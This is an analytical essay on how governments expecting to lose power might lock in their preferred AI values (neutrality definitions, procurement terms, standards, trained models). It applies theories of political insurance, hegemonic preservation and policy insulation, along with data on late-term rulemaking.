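# How Governments Facing Electoral Defeat May Entrench Their Preferred AI Values, and What Deters Them

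## What entrenching AI values before leaving office means

A government entrenches AI values when it decides what AI systems should say, refuse or prioritize, in a form that later governments will struggle to change. Politicians have the clearest reason to try this when they expect to lose power.

Suppose a government has one year left in office and is polling badly. Its tax office, hospitals and schools use language models, the systems behind chatbots, and it now requires every model it buys to follow its own definition of political neutrality. The opposition has promised to write a different definition into the contracts after the election. If the requirement is in an instruction to officials, the new ministers can withdraw it in their first week. The current ministers therefore start considering measures that last longer, such as a statute, a ten-year contract, a technical standard, or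 a model that the supplier has already trained to follow their definition.

The case is invented but close to existing policy. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the White House budget director, told American federal agencies to put neutrality terms into new contracts for language models.

### AI value commitments

The requirement in the example is an AI value commitment, meaning a rule or design choice that settles what an AI system should say, refuse, treat as true or prioritize. Some of these commitments are blatant. For example, Chinese rules from August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values" and not harm the nation's image, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use developers' methods for steering models.

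Even a neutrality rule is a value commitment, because somebody has to decide what neutral means, and there is no agreed answer. Vought's version bars developers from deliberately encoding partisan judgments that the user didn't ask for and can't readily see. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead proposes judging neutrality by how readers respond to the model's answers. Under this test, when groups hold conflicting values, as on abortion or gun control, the model should give answers that win as much approval as possible across the groups while keeping approval roughly equal between them.

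A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Even if a developer never meant to slant anything, one side may like the model's answers on gun control far more than the other does. Adjusting the answers until both sides like them equally requires deliberate political judgments, and may mean softening an awkward fact. So two governments could both write "neutral" into their contracts and get different models.

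A government that sets no rule on AI values is still making a choice about them. If it relies on an outside supplier's model, it may give up control over how the system treats history or national identity, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to buy or build a language model.

### Entrenchment, and mere survival

A government entrenches a decision when it makes that decision harder for successors to reverse than an ordinary decision of the same kind. For example, if governments usually set purchasing terms through internal guidance, as they do, a government that puts those terms into a statute has entrenched them, even though that statute is no harder to repeal than any other.

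In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the law professors Levinson and Sachs (2015) start from a similar idea, that change has become more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. They point out that the idea needs a baseline for comparison. One test is whether change is harder than it would be under a process that tracks what a majority wants now. Another is whether the arrangement is harder to remove than it was to create. The two tests usually give the same answer, but not for the American constitution, which is very hard to amend and was also very hard to adopt.

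A policy can last a long time without being entrenched. Levinson and Sachs give the example of laws against homicide, which may last simply because people keep wanting them. Something similar seems true of parts of American AI policy. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *Five points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, found that the first Trump administration, the Biden administration and the second Trump administration all regulated high-impact AI systems and favoured openness about where the government uses AI. The simplest explanation is that each new administration agreed with the last on those points. The administrations disagreed about equity protections and about notices to people affected by an AI system.

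A successor who wants change can quickly undo commitments that were not made hard to remove, as happened with the Biden administration's main executive order on AI and its memos on buying AI. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office, as a post at the think tank AEI (2025) reported. The White House budget office replaced the memos in April 2025, according to guidance from the Department of Energy (2026).

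The survival of a rule's text also does not prove that the values behind it have lasted. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* criticises the president for attacking "woke" AI without defining the word, which leaves the term open to political reinterpretation. A successor who inherits such a loose rule has no need to repeal it, because new officials can keep the wording and change what it means.

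Levinson and Sachs focus on how people entrench things, either formally or functionally. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules for making changes, as when only a supermajority can repeal a statute. Functional entrenchment works through politics. Their main example is Social Security, the American state pension. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but the programme created a large group of people with a reason to defend it, as Franklin Roosevelt intended. A coalition can also move a decision to an agency or court that listens to its allies. With AI, functional entrenchment might work through suppliers, because companies that have paid to build models around one government's account of neutrality would have money at stake in keeping it. This is a guess based on pensions and labour law, and nobody has shown it happening with AI.

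Entrenchment is not wrong by definition. Constitutions entrench rights, and most people are glad they do. Levinson and Sachs end up doubting that the concept has clear limits, which is a good reason to treat entrenchment as a matter of degree.

The most extreme form of entrenchment is what writers on the long-term future call lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a dominant power that trains a highly capable AI to enforce a constitution, gives it control of the police and the army, and stores copies of the original so that later versions can be checked against it. Values entrenched this way could last indefinitely. An outgoing government in a democracy usually wants only to keep its preferred rules in place for a few years or perhaps a decade, and alarm about one problem should not carry over to the other.

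### Three things that look similar

Clinging to office is the most serious of the practices that resemble entrenching values. To avoid losing an election, a government might use AI to watch its opponents or flood voters with propaganda. A government that entrenches values wants its decisions to outlast its time in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists mechanisms that concentrate power and mechanisms that lock in values as separate challenges from advanced AI.

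A workable test is whether the measure would be of any use to the government if it lost. A neutrality rule in a long contract would be, but propaganda for the coming election would not. Some measures, such as a rule on how chatbots describe the parties, could help the government win and still be useful if it lost. Levinson and Sachs note that rigging elections is itself partly an indirect way of protecting policies. When a measure does both, the assessor has to deal with entrenchment and a threat to the election, which is the more urgent problem.

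Ordinary late policymaking is much more common than deliberate entrenchment. In December 2024, shortly before Biden left office, Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) listed work that agencies still had to finish: guidance on digital authentication, a review of data security risks, and a report to the president on global technical standards. Officials who follow a timetable set before the election are doing their jobs, and they don't always finish. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 that developers of advanced models report on their training plans and safety tests, but the administration left office without a final rule, as ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI* explains. Axios added that the deadlines agencies had already met could be difficult to reverse, so routine work can be hard to undo even if nobody planned it that way. The suspicious signs are a sudden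 change of timetable after the polls turn, or a late change in a policy's form that only makes things harder for the successor.

The last kind of policy that can be mistaken for entrenching AI values concerns AI, arrives late and may be hard to undo, but doesn't settle any values. In his final week, Biden directed two departments to make federal land available for private companies to lease, which the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk* counts as part of his AI legacy. In late 2026, members of both parties tried to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one proposal that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Although a permanent ban sounds firmly entrenched, it would not determine what a model says about, for example,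 abortion.

### The calendar and the instruments

The lame-duck period is the time between an election and the day the winners take office, when the losers still govern. In the United States it runs from early November into January. After Trump's victory, the law firm Mintz (2024) observed that Democrats in Congress might try to pass AI legislation in those weeks, and that Republicans might prefer to wait for the new Congress. The government in the opening example only expects to lose, so it is not yet a lame duck. It has more time to act than a lame duck does, but it is less certain that it will leave office.

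Through procurement, a government can set terms for the goods and services it buys, and a large buyer's terms can have effects well beyond the contract. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* reports that AI companies responded to the American neutrality mandate by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. Agencies can change their terms without a full rulemaking process. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes one American method, the class deviation, which changes an agency's contract rules at once and lasts until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule.

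Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Under ordinary conflict preemption, a state rule gives way where it clashes with a federal one. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, or set a floor that overrides only weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in place. Representative Lori Trahan called for a floor in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Preemption need not carry any values of its own, but a departing majority could use it to stop states controlled by its rivals from writing different rules for AI. Even a temporary bar may have this effect. When a panel discussed a three-year version, a Republican legislator from Utah objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

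Technical standards are shared methods for building, measuring or testing things. A standard for measuring bias has to contain a view of what bias is, however neutral it sounds, and contracts that refer to the standard adopt that view. DC Journal's *AI and the Incoming Administration* reports that Senator Ted Cruz attacked the work of NIST, the American standards agency, as "woke AI 'safety' standards" and a "plan to control speech". Even if he was wrong about NIST, people can put values into standards.

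A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave, used in training. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes an official requirement for such a document to cover the model's principles, their order of priority, the topics it refuses and its system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model before a user types anything. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that written principles are exposed to political lobbying because anyone with influence can press for another line.

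Post-training follows a model's initial, general training and shapes its conduct and stated values. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) studied both stages, measured how training data correlate with models' political stances, and cautioned that people could use such knowledge to shift a model's leanings deliberately. A successor government can delete a sentence from a specification, but the model that learned from it will not change until somebody trains or instructs it differently.

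### Which office the government loses

A president whose party loses the legislature still controls the executive branch. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Trump remained president and kept his executive orders, procurement memos, contract clauses and agency policy statements, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026). The new Congress can investigate these measures, refuse to fund them and hold up appointments. It probably cannot replace them, because a new statute needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. In January, the president's party loses the power to pass its own statutes, including any that would preempt state law. Any rush to entrench its AI values should therefore happen in Congress, since the executive measures can wait another two years.

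A statute is worth far more than an order to a party that loses the presidency but keeps a chamber of Congress. The new president can withdraw orders and memos alone, but repealing a statute requires Congress, and the defeated party can block repeal in the chamber it controls.

A party left without the presidency or either chamber of Congress, as the Democrats were after the 2024 election, has fewer ways to protect its commitments. A Senate minority may still be able to block repeal, since most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Otherwise the party depends on things it doesn't control that the new government would find expensive or disruptive to change, such as signed contracts, standards that industry has adopted and models already in use. Defeated parliamentary governments are usually in this position, because a government that loses its majority generally loses office too.

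### The order of the assessment

Someone who wants to judge a late AI value commitment has five questions to answer, and the order matters.

1. What does the government gain? This depends on how likely it is to lose, how far its rival's values are from its own, and how long the measure would hold. Insurance theory (politicians at risk of losing power build courts, rights or rules that will protect them in opposition) and Ran Hirschl's thesis of hegemonic preservation (threatened elites move decisions to courts to keep their preferences in force) are the main accounts of the motive.
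2. Which instrument does it use? The offices it still holds set the range.
3. How hard is the measure to undo? The useful quantity is the reversal probability, the chance that a successor undoes it during its term.
4. Is the move legitimate? Many countries have a caretaker convention, a rule or custom that a government near or after an election avoids major commitments, but not every late decision breaks it.
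5. What would deter it, and at what cost?

It helps to identify the instrument before judging its legitimacy or choosing a safeguard. Otherwise, people condemn memos that the next government will discard anyway, or put an expiry date on a memo when a supplier has already trained a model that the date won't affect.

Direct evidence on all five is thin. No study found so far measures how often losing governments entrench AI values or how long such commitments last. Most of the evidence below on motives and durability concerns courts, regulations and appointments, and it may not apply to software that developers replace every few months.

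The closest work on AI, Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), considers the problem from the successor's side. It builds a formal model in which a state sets its safeguards, then adopts AI-assisted procedures under pressure to modernise, and then passes both to a new executive, who may be democratic or autocratic. The new executive can learn exactly what passes review from the same checks that make AI decisions reviewable. Past a certain point, making the procedures more standard and easier to audit can raise the risk of abuse, because a bad-faith successor learns the limits faster. The model is not based on data and does not cover governments trying to fix values, but it does suggest a reason for the ministers in the opening example to hesitate. If they build an efficient system for holding every model to their definition of neutrality, the opposition will inherit it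 and may only need to replace that definition with its own.

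## Estimating what a government gains by tying its successor's hands

The ministers in the opening example can issue an instruction to officials with almost no effort. A statute or a ten-year contract would take time and political favours, and if they won the election after all, they would be stuck with a rule they could not easily change. Whether a more durable measure is worth the trouble depends on how likely they are to lose, how much they would dislike the opposition's definition, and whether the measure would actually bind the next government.

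Political scientists, lawyers and economists have studied the choice to tie a successor's hands in constitutional courts, public debt and government agencies. None of their theories is about AI, so the applications to AI values below are extrapolations.

### Threatened elites

Politicians in many countries have strengthened their courts, even though a court that can strike down laws limits what politicians can do. Hirschl (2004), in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism*, argues that they do so when they expect to fare better before judges than in elected bodies. He calls this hegemonic preservation.

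The main actors in Hirschl's account are political elites who have long been in charge and are losing their grip on parliament, usually because groups that used to have little representation are gaining it. Their allies are business leaders, who want property and trade out of the reach of majorities, and senior judges, who want more influence and a better international reputation. Since businesses and judges nearly always favour stronger courts, Hirschl thinks the timing depends on when the politicians change their minds. He doubts that a sincere belief in human rights can explain why Canada acted in 1982, or Israel in 1992, and not ten years earlier.

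South Africa is his most detailed case. For most of the twentieth century, the white governments opposed a bill of rights, and a 1958 law barred the courts from ruling on whether an act of parliament was valid. In April 1986 the justice minister asked the Law Commission to study "group and human rights", two years after declaring that a bill of rights would be inconsistent with Afrikaner tradition. The commission, which had no black members, recommended an entrenched bill in 1989, and President F.W. de Klerk announced in February 1990 that a future constitution would need one. By then the ruling National Party could see that it would be a minority in any parliament elected by the whole population. It pressed for strong property rights and weak rights to strike and bargain collectively. It won on property, and Roelf Meyer, its chief constitutional negotiator, said afterwards that "we got what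 we wanted".

The timing fits Hirschl's thesis very well. But the African National Congress, which expected to govern, also accepted judicial review, although on a simple reading of the thesis it had good reason to refuse. Hirschl suggests that it wanted to reassure foreign investors and keep money from leaving the country. He may be right, but then the losers' motive explains only why one side agreed.

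Hirschl describes similar cases in three other countries. In Canada, English-speaking, business-oriented federalists supported the Charter of Rights in response to Quebec separatism and a changing population. In Israel, the secular middle class was losing its hold on parliament when it secured two new basic laws. In New Zealand, business interests that favoured deregulation supported the politicians behind the 1990 Bill of Rights Act. That act doesn't let courts strike down statutes, so it constrained later governments much less than the others did.

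The elites in these cases feared a long decline more than the next election, and they wanted to protect more than particular laws. Hirschl (2004), in *Hegemonic Preservation in Action*, applies the thesis to the European Union's draft constitution and describes power-holders who entrench their "privileges, worldviews and policy preferences". The thesis is relevant to AI because a rule on what a chatbot should treat as true comes close to entrenching a worldview.

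Hirschl expects elites to hand power to a court when the public thinks the court is impartial, the elites largely control who sits on it, and its rulings reliably match the elites' views. If the same holds for AI, a declining government would entrust its definition of neutrality to a standards body or an auditor only if that body looked non-partisan and the government's allies ran it. An assessor could check both conditions from the appointment rules.

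Governments can also delegate decisions to avoid blame. Hirschl notes that politicians pass disputes to courts when any decision would lose them votes, as American politicians have done with abortion. A government that asks an outside panel to decide how chatbots should discuss abortion may be doing so only for this reason.

### Parties that might lose

Tom Ginsburg developed insurance theory in a 2003 book on constitutional courts in new Asian democracies. According to the theory, a party that doesn't know whether it will win the next election wants a court that can protect it from the winners if it loses, and it accepts that the court will also restrain it if it wins. A party that is confident of staying in power doesn't need this protection.

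The prediction is that the closer the contest is when politicians write the rules, the stronger the court will be. Hirschl describes three cases from Ginsburg. In South Korea, three parties of roughly equal strength were deadlocked, and in 1988 they created a fairly strong and independent constitutional court. In Mongolia, the former Communist Party was strong but could not dictate terms, and the court created in 1992 was moderately strong. In Taiwan, a single party under a powerful leader controlled the transition, and the court stayed weak. Southern Europe followed the same pattern in the 1970s. Spain and Portugal, where no party dominated, quickly adopted strong constitutional review, while Greece, where one party held over 70 percent of the assembly's seats, did not.

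Hirschl accepts this account for countries in transition, where nobody can foresee who will govern. He disagrees with Ginsburg about countries with settled institutions, where an established elite can see its support shrinking and acts while it still can. His main counterexample is Israel's 1992 reform. The coalition behind it included members of both the governing Likud party and Labour, the main opposition, so he concludes that competition between parties can't explain the reform. The example is weaker than he suggests, because two evenly matched parties could both want insurance.

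If the theories apply to AI at all, they suggest different measures. A party facing a close election doesn't know whether it will be in government or in opposition, so it should want a measure it could accept in either position, such as a testing body with members from both parties. An elite that expects to be outvoted from now on has less reason to want fairness between the parties, and should want people who share its definition of neutrality to be in charge of applying it.

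Political insurance can protect a party's ability to compete in elections or its policies. According to the constitutional scholar Sergio Verdugo (2019), some scholars think of it as protecting the political rights of likely losers, so that a dominant coalition can't make future elections less competitive. In AI policy, a ban on chatbots that disfavour opposition candidates would be insurance of this kind. A rule that chatbots must describe gun control in the outgoing government's terms would protect a policy, and the party could still compete at the next election without that rule. *The Forms and Limits of Constitutions as Political Insurance* (Dixon and Ginsburg, 2017) revisits the theory to examine what forms such insurance takes and where it fails, but Verdugo says research on its limits is still scarce.

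### Debts and clumsy agencies

Public borrowing can restrict a successor without any constitutional change. In a 1989 model by Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson, a government that dislikes public spending expects a successor that likes it. The government borrows more than it otherwise would, so the successor has to repay the debt and has less to spend. In a 1990 model by Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, two parties want to spend money on different things. Each borrows too much when in office because some of the repayments will come out of the other's budget.

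The new government in these models is legally free to spend what it likes, but it has less money. The nearest equivalent in AI policy is probably a long contract with a large cancellation fee. A new government could cancel the contract for a model trained on the old definition of neutrality, but it would have to pay the fee and buy a replacement. The analogy is imperfect because governments repay debts partly so that they can borrow again, and they may care much less about upsetting one software supplier.

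*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) describes Terry Moe's 1989 theory of why groups in power insulate agencies. In Moe's account, a group in power can design an agency as it likes but doesn't own it, so its enemies may run the agency after the next election. The group therefore insulates the agency by writing very detailed legislation, hiring professionals who will guard their own independence, limiting political oversight, placing the agency in a friendly part of government and giving the courts a bigger role.

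All this makes the agency worse at its job and harder for its own creators to direct. Moe thought groups accept the damage because they are unsure they will keep power, which would explain why so much of American government looks badly designed. A neutrality law for AI could go wrong in the same way. If ministers wrote every test question and passing score into the statute, the opposition would find it hard to bend the law to its own purposes, but the ministers would also find it hard to update the tests after a new kind of model had made them useless.

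De Figueiredo also reports an argument by Moe and Caldwell that insulation through legislation suits the American system better than a parliamentary one. In the United States, many people can block a new law, and many can also block its repeal. In a parliamentary system, the next majority can repeal a law as easily as the current one passed it. If this is right, parliamentary governments that want to entrench AI values should prefer long contracts or trained models to statutes, though nobody has tested this.

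### When restraint pays better

De Figueiredo's work is the main challenge to the view that a government which fears losing has good reason to lock in its policies. He agrees with Moe that politicians worry about their successors, but points out that elections repeat, so a party that wrecks its rival's programmes can expect the same treatment later.

His first model is an endlessly repeated game between two groups. In each round, group A wins power with probability γ, and otherwise group B does. The winner carries out its own programme and decides whether to overturn the other group's. If it does, it gets 1 for that round and the loser gets 0. If not, both get β, a number between 0 and 1. Each group values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one. Each starts by leaving the other's programme alone, but if its own is ever overturned, it will overturn everything from then on.

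Group A can show restraint and get β in every round, or get 1 now and then 1 only in the later rounds it wins. Restraint is at least as good for A if β ≥ 1 − δ + δγ. The condition for group B is the same, with its chance of winning, 1 − γ, in place of γ.

Suppose that δ is 0.9, so both groups care a lot about the future. If they are evenly matched, each will show restraint as long as β is at least 0.55. If A wins 80 percent of the time, B needs a β of only 0.28, because it is usually out of power and has more to gain from a truce. But A needs 0.82, because it will usually be in a position to take the full prize. Both have to agree, so a truce is much harder to sustain when one side dominates. Uncertain elections therefore give each side a reason to behave well, because either could lose, which contradicts the idea that they make politicians destructive.

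The model requires β to be above one half, so the two programmes together must be worth more than a single programme that the winner keeps to itself. This could be true if both sides value stable policy, or if they care about different parts of it. It is uncertain whether this holds for AI values. A rule that AI models should be open about their sources is compatible with a rule that they should avoid unrequested political opinions, but two conflicting definitions of neutrality can't both govern the same answer. De Figueiredo shows that restraint can survive direct conflict on a single issue if both groups dislike extremes enough to accept a position in between. Such a compromise seems possible on how cautious an AI model should be, but is harder to imagine on whether it should treat a particular claim as true.

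In the second model, a group can insulate its programme the first time it gains power, which makes the programme permanent but less valuable to the group. A group that seldom wins will accept a large loss of value, because otherwise it will usually have nothing. A group that usually wins would be giving up value for protection it rarely needs. When the groups are evenly matched, the result depends on how much value a group loses by insulating, and either both tend to insulate or neither does.

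*Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2002) separates its results by political system. Where few people can block a change, groups are most likely to cooperate when election outcomes are most uncertain. Where many people can block a change, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies. De Figueiredo concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare, so electoral competition isn't a major cause of inefficient government.

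His working paper illustrates this with American tariffs. Between 1871 and 1931, Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 18 out of 30 congresses and Democrats in only five. Republicans generally raised tariffs, though they passed a cut in 1909, and Democrats lowered them, so each party undid the other's work. When the Democrats got another chance in 1934, they moved control over tariffs from Congress to the president to make their cuts last longer. De Figueiredo treats them as the weak group, using a rare turn in power to protect its policies. But the Democrats were beginning a long period of dominance, so if he is right about their motive, they judged their prospects by their past record and were wrong. An assessor should therefore look at what a government believed about its chances, even if it was mistaken.

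Early radio regulation is his example of a strong group that didn't insulate. Broadcasters wanted regulation in the 1920s and faced little organised opposition. Congress gave the new radio commission wide discretion to act in the public interest. This fits his model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Congress didn't know enough about a new technology to write detailed rules.

The two main American parties are closely matched and regularly replace each other, so on this theory they have good reason to leave some of each other's AI policy alone. The record is mixed. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order at once, and the rules for high-impact systems may have survived more because both parties agreed with them than because his administration held back.

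### If the next term looks like the last one that matters

In de Figueiredo's truce, a government shows restraint today because it wants its rival to do the same after some future election. It might not show that restraint if it believed the next government would settle AI values for good.

A government completely convinced that nothing after the next term would count for much would probably not keep the truce. In the model, that belief amounts to a very low δ. If δ falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the minimum β that two evenly matched groups need to keep the truce rises from 0.55 to 0.9. If δ were zero, they would need a β of 1, which the model rules out. This is an inference from the mathematics, and no study has tested it on AI policy.

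Some restraint might survive for two reasons. First, a government may be wrong to believe that its successors could never change the models they use. That would take something close to the lock-in that Forethought describes, and an ordinary purchasing rule falls far short of that. Second, parties will face each other again on taxes, judges, immigration and other issues. If a government fixed AI values unfairly, a rival that could no longer do anything about AI could still retaliate in one of these areas. That threat would weaken only if ministers thought control over AI would settle those disputes as well.

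A belief in a final round can also spread. If the opposition hears ministers say that the next term will decide everything, it has less reason to expect restraint from them or to show any itself, so the belief could end the truce whether or not it is true.

### Why a successor would obey

All of these theories assume that a government can sometimes bind its successors. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why any such attempt should work. He uses the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. A government has no rope, only written rules, and the successors it wants to bind will control the state. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that whoever can make the laws can repeal the ones that trouble him.

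Saying that the courts will enforce the rule doesn't help much without an explanation of why a government would obey the courts. Levinson quotes another scholar's question about why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels."

Levinson argues that commitments last when powerful people continue to have reasons to keep them. One of his examples, taken from the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, is England after the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over the Crown's finances and the judges became independent, so the Crown could no longer easily seize property or refuse to repay its loans. Lenders then charged it lower interest rates. The limits on the Crown's power therefore brought it more money, which gave it a reason to accept them.

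Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may also keep a commitment because each wants the other to respect its rules, as in de Figueiredo's truce. Levinson mentions that scholars have used this to explain why the Senate filibuster survived. A third possibility is that switching back and forth is worse than keeping either policy, as may be true in Levinson's example of a country that nationalises its industries under one government and privatises them under the next. A new government might similarly keep an AI rule it dislikes because hospitals and tax offices can't replace their systems after every election.

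The outgoing ministers should therefore ask who will want to keep their definition of neutrality after they leave office. Suppliers may want to if changing it would cost them money. So might officials who have learned to work with it, or new ministers who find it tolerable. If nobody does, a statute will delay the opposition only until it has the votes to change the law.

The next government has a reason to leave a fair rule alone, but if the rule obviously favours the losers, it has a reason to spend time and money removing it. A one-sided lock is therefore least secure where the losers most want it, unless it works through something physical or financial that the winners can't quickly change. This is also an inference, but it follows directly from Levinson's argument about incentives.

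### A threshold for the decision

A simple formula can bring these considerations together. It is an original illustration that doesn't come from any of the works above, and its numbers are invented. A government gains by entrenching a value commitment if

p(q₀ − q₁)L > K + (1 − p)F

Here p is the chance that the government loses the election. The reversal probability is q₀ if the government leaves the commitment in an ordinary form and q₁ if it adds the lock. L is the loss it would suffer if a successor reversed the commitment. K is what it gives up to build the lock, including the concessions needed to get it adopted. F is what it loses in flexibility if it wins and is bound by its own rule. L, K and F can be measured in any unit, as long as all three use the same one.

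The left side is the expected benefit of the lock, which helps the government only if it loses, and only to the extent that the lock makes reversal less likely. The right side includes K, which the government bears whether it wins or loses, and F, which it bears only if it stays in office.

Suppose the opposition would withdraw an instruction to officials with probability q₀ = 0.9, but would repeal a statute with probability q₁ = 0.4. Let L be 100, K be 10 and F be 20. The condition becomes 50p > 10 + 20(1 − p), or 70p > 30, so the government should entrench if its chance of defeat is above about 0.43. In general, the threshold is (K + F) divided by ((q₀ − q₁)L + F).

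| Case | What changes | Chance of defeat above which locking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 0.43 |
| AI changes quickly and a fixed rule soon becomes a burden | F = 60 | 0.64 |
| The government thinks far more is at stake | L = 400 | 0.14 |
| Both of these | F = 60, L = 400 | 0.27 |
| The lock is weak | q₁ = 0.7 | 0.75 |
| The lock would end a truce with the rival worth 20 | K = 30 | 0.71 |

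Fast-changing technology makes governments more cautious about entrenchment. A party that expects a close election, with a chance of defeat around 0.5, would entrench in the starting case but not if F were 60. Politicians expect a court or a bill of rights to remain useful for decades, but a definition of neutrality that fits today's chatbots may be a nuisance within two years, and it could hamper the government that wrote it.

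High stakes work in the other direction and can outweigh this. If ministers put their loss from a reversal at 400 instead of 100, even a government with a safe lead in the polls might entrench, since a 15 percent chance of losing the election would be enough. Believing that the next term will settle AI values for good would raise the perceived loss in this way. It would also make a truce with the other party worth less, which would lower K. Together, the two changes reduce the threshold from 0.71, in a case where the truce mattered, to 0.14.

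The decision changes once a government has actually lost. In the formula, p is then equal to 1 and F drops out, because the government will never have to live under its own rule. It gains from a lock whenever (q₀ − q₁)L is greater than K, which in the starting case means K is less than 50. A lame-duck government has little reason to care whether the rule will still make sense in two years. But it also has less time and fewer allies, so K may be much higher than before the election. Hirschl's threatened elites are in a similar position if they expect to be in the minority from now on.

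Levinson's puzzle bears on q₁. In the starting case, a lock that cuts the reversal probability by less than ten percentage points isn't worth building, even for a government that is certain to lose. If a government gives up a lot to build such a weak lock, an assessor should suspect another motive, such as pleasing its supporters. Safeguards would work mainly by raising K or q₁.

The formula counts only one election and assumes that the government knows its own chances. It also assumes that the worst a lock can do is fail, which is too optimistic if a successor can use inherited procedures for its own ends, as in Peterson's model.

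## What governments facing defeat have done outside AI

If insurance theory is right, politicians should constrain their successors more often when they expect to lose. Political scientists have tested this on constitutional courts, and researchers have counted the rules that American presidents issue before leaving office. Outgoing majorities in the United States, Poland, Germany and Hungary have also made well-known attempts to constrain their successors. Some of these lasted, but the winners reversed others within weeks.

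### Elections and the power of courts

*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg 2014) is the broadest test, covering 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. It compares domestic electoral politics, the spread of ideas, federalism, and international norms as explanations for why countries let judges strike down laws. It finds substantial evidence for electoral politics and no general evidence for the others. The model controls for fixed differences between countries and for what other countries were doing, so the result can't simply come from some countries always having been more legalistic.

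This is good evidence for the basic idea of insurance. But a government can ignore powers that the constitution gives judges, and election results are only a proxy for what politicians believed about their chances and how much they feared losing. An assessor also can't use a worldwide pattern in court-building to work out how much more likely a particular government is to act at a 70 percent chance of defeat than at 30 percent.

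Ginsburg ran an earlier and much smaller test in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, comparing features of Eastern European courts with the strength of the largest party in each legislature. Party strength is a more direct measure of the threat of defeat, but the region has few countries, and many of them were writing constitutions in the same years and under similar outside pressure.

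In new democracies, electoral competition can instead make courts less independent. Popova (2012) studied 1,000 decisions by lower courts in Russia and Ukraine between 1998 and 2004. Politics distorted justice in both countries, but politicians in power put more pressure on the courts in Ukraine, where elections were more competitive. She argues that leaders whose hold on power is weakening try to use the courts to stay in office. The two countries differed in other ways too, but her study seriously challenges the view that close elections reliably produce independent judges.

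Both findings can be true because Ginsburg and Versteeg study how politicians write the rules, while Popova studies how they treat sitting judges. A government that expects to lose can set up protections for after it leaves office, or it can use whatever it controls to avoid losing. Building a trusted court takes years, so it can't protect a minister who fears arrest next month.

If the same is true of AI, ministers in a tight race might pressure chatbot suppliers before the vote rather than set up a neutral body to test the chatbots.

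### Late rules in Washington

American presidents leave office on a fixed date and agencies publish their rules, so it is easy to count the rules issued in a president's final months, which researchers call midnight rules. *Federal Rulemaking* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, counted "economically significant" rules, generally those with an effect of $100 million or more a year. It compared each president's last 120 days with the same period in the three years before.

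| President leaving | Rules in last 120 days | Rules in the same days of the three earlier years | Rules per week before election day | Rules per week after election day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 2000–01 | 45 | 12 to 19 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Bush, 2008–09 | 56 | 16 to 22 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Obama, 2016–17 | 55 | 22 to 33 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Trump, 2020–21 | 67 | 13 to 33 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Eleven of Trump's 67 rules dealt with the pandemic. Even without those, his agencies published 2.6 times as many rules as in an average earlier year.

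The weekly rates are more useful for judging motive, because they show what agencies did once they knew the other party would take office. The rate rose after election day under Clinton, Obama and Trump. It fell slightly under Bush, whose chief of staff had told agencies to finish their rules by 1 November. Trump's case is the most interesting because he was the only one of the four who could have stayed in office. His agencies published 12 of the rules before the election and 55 after it. The pace had also risen at that time of year earlier in his term, but only from 0.8 rules a week to 1.5.

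All this fits the theory, but an approaching deadline could also explain it. A handover between two presidents of the same party would help separate the two explanations, but that last happened in 1989. In all four of GAO's cases, the other party took over.

The surge is at least predictable. Before Obama left office, scholars used data from past transitions to forecast that he would issue more of these rules than his three predecessors had. The Regulatory Review's *Measuring the Obama Administration's Historic Midnight Surge* (2017) reports that the forecasts were remarkably accurate and that he issued 41 rules between 1 November 2016 and 19 January 2017. GAO's total for Obama is higher because it counts from September.

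Researchers disagree about whether there was a midnight surge in rulemaking in 2020–21. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, a research group at George Washington University, sees no marked spike under Trump, because his agencies had issued large numbers of rules throughout 2020 in response to the pandemic. GAO compares the final months with the same months in earlier years, so its method can show a surge even when the whole year was busy. Neither count is wrong, but GAO's threefold increase doesn't by itself show a last-minute rush.

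In Biden's last year, the rush to publish rules came early. Agencies published 34 economically significant rules in April 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, while a normal month has fewer than five. That was the most for any month in a dataset that starts under Reagan, even though the threshold for counting most rules as economically significant had by then risen to $200 million.

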